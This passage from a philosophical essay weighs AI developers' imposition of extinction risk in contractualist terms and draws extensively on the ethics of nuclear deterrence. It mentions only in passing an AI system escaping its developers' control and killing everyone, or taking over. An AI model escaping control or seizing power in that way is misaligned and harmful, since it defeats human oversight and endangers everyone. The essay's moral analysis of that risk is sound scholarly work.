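If any of these solutions works, an AI takeover that left later generations alive but badly off would wrong them, but ending humanity would not. This seems right when the alternative to extinction is endless misery. It is much harder to accept when their lives after a takeover would have been good, only less good than they might have been. In that case, a developer would have to answer to later generations for the takeover, but only to the present generation for wiping out everyone.

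### How much the extra losses add

The remaining extra losses are those that make a living person's own life go worse, and they have a rough upper limit. If extinction spoils what you have already done, you can also lose at most the value of your life so far. Nadia, who is about 40 and has 40 years left, would then lose at most twice as much as she would in an ordinary death.

The same limit applies to Lena, who is 20, and George, who is about 80. As before, a successful launch would give each of them 20 more years, and a five-year wait would remove the risk of extinction. The table shows how the balance between them changes if extinction would also cancel part of the value of their past lives, assuming that all past years have been equally valuable.

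| Share of past life's value that extinction cancels | Lena's expected loss from a 1% risk | Risk at which Lena's and George's complaints are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 292 days | 8.7% |
| A tenth | 300 days | 7.9% |
| Half | 329 days | 5.9% |
| All of it | 365 days | 4.5% |

The share of a life's value that depends on humanity's future is probably closer to a tenth than to all of it, since Scheffler expects friendship and relief from pain to keep their value, and most people's lives contain a lot of both. Even on the most extreme assumption, the limit on risk falls by only about half. Most of that fall comes from George, who has 80 years behind him and so has more to lose if the value of those years depends on the future. This gives him, too, more reason to fear the launch, which weakens his complaint against waiting.

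These additions are small compared with the disagreement about probability, since they multiply Lena's complaint by 1.25 at most.

Fear is different because people feel it whether or not extinction happens. Suppose that worrying about AI makes each of the next 25 years 1% worse for someone. That is equivalent to a certain loss of about three months of life, almost as much as the 100 days that the same person would lose in expectation from a 1% risk of extinction spread over those years. If the risk is only 0.1%, the loss from worry is about nine times the expected loss from extinction. This part of the complaint is not discounted by the probability of extinction, and it belongs to Finneron-Burns's fourth reason.

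Contractualists should count this fear only when it is a reasonable response to the evidence. Otherwise, someone who was terrified of a harmless technology could stop it. A 1% risk is also unlikely to produce anything like the despair of James's infertile world, since the cancer researcher can still be 99% confident that extinction won't waste her work. People would also be frightened if each of them faced a separate 1% risk of death, so only part of the worry comes from the thought that humanity might end.

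A company could reduce people's worry by hiding the danger, but that seems a poor answer to their complaint about it. Scheffler imagines that people in a doomed world could take a drug that made them falsely believe humanity would survive. Their projects would matter to them again, but Scheffler thinks few of us would consider this as good as humanity actually surviving.

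## Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

Nuclear deterrence is the closest precedent for AI extinction risk, although a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. For about eighty years, a few governments have exposed nearly everyone to a danger that could kill them along with their children and friends. Most of those at risk never agreed to it, and many live in countries with no nuclear weapons and no say in their use. The wartime fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere is a weaker precedent because it concerned a single test, while deterrence became a permanent policy.

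Deterrence means threatening to retaliate in order to prevent an attack. But retaliation might be suicidal, so an enemy may not believe the threat. Weiner (2023) describes the strategist Thomas Schelling's answer, "the threat that leaves something to chance". The side making the threat doesn't fully control whether it will follow through, so both sides have reason to avoid a crisis. On this account, the policy works partly by creating some risk of an unwanted war.

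Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics of the Bomb* distinguishes two main arguments against deterrence, one about the intentions behind it and one about its consequences. AI developers may create a risk of mass death, but they don't intend to kill anyone, so whether the case against deterrence also applies to them depends on which argument it rests on.

### The intention to kill

Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, argues that the problem with deterrence is "the precise intent to kill". He says that a terrorist who will set off a bomb only if his demands are refused is morally a murderer, even if he hopes that nobody gets hurt. A government that threatens to destroy cities has the same kind of conditional intention.

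Grisez developed the argument in a book with fellow Catholic thinkers John Finnis and Joseph Boyle. Hanink's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* recounts their comparison with a bank robber who takes a hostage. The three don't think leaders can escape the objection by secretly bluffing. As The New York Review of Books explains, the submarine crews who would fire the missiles can't be bluffing, because the system depends on their readiness to obey. The three conclude that the West should give up its deterrent even if this leads to Soviet domination.

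Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, accepts that carrying out the threat would be wrong but denies that intending to must be. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to end the human race. But if the intention works, nobody ever has to act on it, so Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. (He also argues that a rational and morally good leader could not form this intention, knowing that there would be conclusive reasons not to follow through.)

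A contractualist can't simply adopt this defence, because Kavka assumes that when enough lives are at stake, we should do whatever has the best expected results, which means adding up harms to different people. He also limits his argument to cases where the risk of actually retaliating is small, to satisfy those who think killing the innocent is always wrong, so even his defence of the intention to retaliate depends on the probability of war.

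McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks that its reliance on an intention to kill innocent people is a bad reason to oppose it. If the ban on such intentions has exceptions, good enough consequences might justify deterrence. If it has none, running a deterrent that keeps the peace is just as wrong as destroying cities. McMahan finds this absurd and doubts that supporters of the objection believe it. In 1983, the American Catholic bishops condemned the intention to kill innocent people, but still conditionally accepted deterrence instead of demanding that the United States disarm at once.

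McMahan also compares two imaginary countries. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate if attacked, while Incertia's leaders have scruples and have deliberately not decided whether they would. Enemies sense Incertia's doubts and are more likely to attack it, so on balance Incertia is more likely to use its weapons. The objection to intending retaliation applies only to Sinceria, although Incertia's policy is more dangerous.

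### Holding people hostage

The philosopher Steven Lee objected that deterrence resembles hostage-taking. Dill and Sagan summarise his point in *Law, Ethics, and Nuclear Weapons*, writing that deterrence puts millions of civilians at risk to prevent actions beyond their control. Grisez notes that these civilians include small children and old people, who clearly take no part in their leaders' wrongs.

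Contractualists can take this complaint seriously because Scanlon lets people object to disrespectful treatment as well as to harm. A Russian child could complain today about being a hostage, even if nobody ever fires a missile, so this part of the complaint doesn't shrink with the probability of war. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes targeting an enemy's military power and senior leaders instead of its population. That might answer the child's complaint, but people in other countries would still be in danger. Dworkin observes in *Nuclear Intentions* that anyone there harmed by fallout or a nuclear winter is a noncombatant on any view.

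A nuclear deterrent works because people are in danger. An AI company gains nothing from the danger its system creates and would prefer to remove it, so it isn't taking hostages in this sense. A government would be taking hostages if it threatened to release a deadly AI system unless its enemies backed down.

Dill and Sagan also report a more practical objection, which they attribute to Henry Shue. Deterrence requires armed forces to be constantly ready to do something immoral, and this readiness may make nuclear war more likely. This objection is about risk, and an AI developer could face a similar one.

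### Imposing the risk

McMahan replaces the objection to intentions with a principle about risk. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong for citizens to support a policy that might lead to mass killing in their name. But McMahan allows that the risk might be justified if abandoning deterrence would have much worse expected consequences than keeping it.

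Even this version doesn't fit AI perfectly, because McMahan is concerned with the risk that people will deliberately use the weapons. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and killed everyone, those deaths might not be anyone's choice. But the victims would die in either case, and their complaint about having been exposed to the danger still applies.

Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, assesses the danger of nuclear deterrence from the standpoint of each person exposed to it. In line with the ex ante view, he sees little moral difference between a dictator who will execute one person drawn by lot from a group of 100 and one who takes a 1% chance of executing them all.

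### How likely is nuclear war?

Goodin's *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* begins with Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s remark that Pearl Harbor left Americans resolved to make their nation "war-proof". Deterrence can at best make war unlikely, and the strength of each person's complaint depends on how unlikely war is.

Nobody knows the annual probability of nuclear war. Toby Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century, which Shulman and Thornley use, comes to about 1 in 2,000 a year. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*. In a calculation included in the same article, the physicist Richard Garwin assumes, rather than estimates, a 1% chance in the current year. His figure is still a useful comparison because it is about twenty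 times Ord's and not obviously too high.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against Snow's certainty that one would come, but it only weakly favors Ord's rate over a rate of 1% a year. At 1% a year, there would still have been a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war. At Ord's rate, the chance would have been 96%.

### Citizens and bystanders

Lee (1993) writes in *The moral problem* that nuclear weapons create conflicts both within morality and between morality and prudence. For a contractualist, one conflict within morality is between the people deterrence protects and the people it only endangers.

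Daniel lives in Chicago and Grace in Accra, and each has 40 years left to live. Suppose a full-scale war would kill half of all Americans. For people elsewhere, we can use Lackey's illustration of a nuclear winter that kills 200 million people outside the United States, about 4.3% of the population there when he wrote. The table treats 25 years of risk as if it were immediate.

| Chance of full-scale war | Chance over 25 years | Daniel's expected loss | Grace's expected loss |
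|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a century | 1.3% | 93 days | 8 days |
| 1% a year | 22% | 4 years 5 months | 140 days |

In the first row, Grace's annual risk of death is about 2 in 100,000, half the annual risk from a 0.1% chance of AI extinction over 25 years. In the second row, it is about 4 in 10,000, roughly the same as from a 1% chance over the same period.

The strength of their complaints also depends on what would happen without deterrence. Suppose that if the United States disarmed, there would be no nuclear war but a 10% chance of foreign domination, which Daniel considers as bad as losing five years of life. Disarmament would then be as bad for him, in expectation, as losing six months of life. If the chance of war under deterrence is 5% a century, he is about 90 days better off with deterrence, and his complaint against disarming is eleven times as strong as Grace's complaint against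 the deterrent. If the chance is 1% a year, he would be far better off disarming, and both of them can object to deterrence.

Grace's complaint makes a difference only when the chance of war over 25 years is between 2.3% and 2.5%. Below that range, Daniel's complaint is stronger than hers, and above it, he also wants to disarm. It doesn't matter that billions of people are in Grace's position, because under contractualism their complaints can't be added together.

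This result is awkward for anyone who thinks bystander states have the best case against nuclear weapons, but it depends on Grace being much less likely than Daniel to die. If a war killed half of all people everywhere, her complaint would outweigh his at 1.25% and above. AI extinction is more like this second case, since it would kill everyone in both Accra and Chicago. The precedent therefore understates how strongly people outside the countries that build AI could object.

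Grace also has a complaint about fairness. Lackey cites the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that imposing a risk is fair when the other person can impose a similar risk in return. Drivers endanger one another, but countries without nuclear weapons can't reciprocate, and the nuclear powers are trying hard to stop them from acquiring the weapons. In 1985, Lackey counted five countries that practised nuclear deterrence, with a third of the world's population, so the other two-thirds bore a risk they couldn't impose in return. There are now nine nuclear-armed states, but an even smaller share of humanity can build the most powerful AI. It is hard to convert this complaint into a number of days of life.

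Some bystanders do benefit, because the United States promises to defend its allies. Lackey doubts that those allies felt much safer. Britain and France had built their own nuclear forces, and he thinks they mainly feared that the superpowers would fight a nuclear war over British or French territory.

### If only one side stopped

Defenders of deterrence argue that giving it up unilaterally would be more dangerous than keeping it. The Strategist asks whether the United States could still deter Russian aggression in Europe if it destroyed its arsenal. The New York Review of Books raises the possibility that small powers or even bandits could extort concessions from disarmed countries, or that disarmament would bring to power fanatics who would rebuild the weapons.

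In an earlier article, Lackey argued that a two-sided war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence would then save lives overall only if it cut the chance of war by a factor of more than fifteen, and he didn't believe it did. A contractualist would want separate figures for each country. Many of the extra deaths in a two-sided war would be outside the United States, so an American would probably gain less from disarming than the ratio of fifteen suggests.

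People also disagree about whether nuclear war or Soviet domination would be worse. McMahan (1986) notes that someone who would rather live under Soviet rule than die might prefer a policy that made war less likely and domination more likely. He regards war as the worse outcome for countries that would take no part in it.

AI developers use a similar defence when they say that less careful rivals would go ahead without them. It fits nuclear deterrence better, because an arsenal is meant to keep a rival from attacking, whereas one company's AI launch doesn't usually stop another's.

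A deterrent can also succeed without anybody using it, whereas a company that launches a dangerous AI system has already done the thing that might kill everyone. A developer who built such a system and kept it locked away would be a closer match. But McMahan calls it absurd to say that deterrence is the best way to ensure that we never use nuclear weapons, because we couldn't use them if we didn't have them. His reply also applies to the developer, since a company that stopped building dangerous AI would remove all the risk from its own systems, whatever its rivals did.

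Some people suggested that the United States had already done its share for international safety by not waging preventive war after 1945. Lackey compares this to a driver wanting credit for not driving drunk. AI companies sometimes cite their restraint similarly, but holding back a system that was plainly too dangerous to release does not entitle a company to impose another risk.

As with AI launches, this case for keeping an arsenal would lapse if the rivals accepted an agreement that everyone could verify.

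### Law and arms control

In 1996, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that the threat or use of these weapons "would generally be contrary to the rules of international law". But the court said it could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme cases of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Dill and Sagan call this a caveat that swallows the rule whole. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer argued that no legal system may require a state to commit suicide, while Judge Christopher Weeramantry thought the court should have declared nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances.

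A contractualist would ask why the possible exception mentions only the survival of the state that uses the weapons. If fallout or famine threatened to destroy a neutral country, its people would have as much at stake as the people of the state using the weapons.

In 2017, 122 states endorsed a treaty banning nuclear weapons. When it came into force in 2021, none of its 86 signatories had nuclear weapons. The treaty binds only the countries that join, so it does not bind the states that create most of the risk.

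Arms control between the nuclear powers is also in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had a final expiry date of February 2026. Dill and Sagan describe an emerging three-way arms race as China expands its arsenal. They say that Vladimir Putin's threats to use nuclear weapons first have been much more direct than Nikita Khrushchev's during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and Russia have also developed smaller warheads, which might make deterrence more credible, nuclear war more likely, or both.

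### Eighty years of toleration

Surviving deterrence for so long doesn't show that it was justifiable, and neither does putting up with it. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road. People can also tolerate deterrence without consenting to it. Most never had a choice, and 122 governments endorsed a ban on nuclear weapons when they had the chance.

Many who accepted deterrence in the 1980s meant to do so only temporarily. The American bishops called it a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament, but such acceptance had no time limit. *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* (2012) argues that Russia and the United States came to treat the doctrine as "an elemental truth not open to meaningful doubt", and that its provisional moral acceptance needs reexamining. Rendall (2007) adds that deterrence may make war less likely for us while leaving the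 catastrophe to a later generation, which is a reason for haste.

A supposedly temporary risk is much larger in total if it persists. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance that one ever happens is about 5%. If it stays at 1% a year, the chance over the next century is 63%. A government that lets AI companies run a serious risk until their rivals agree to stop should therefore say at the outset when that permission will end.
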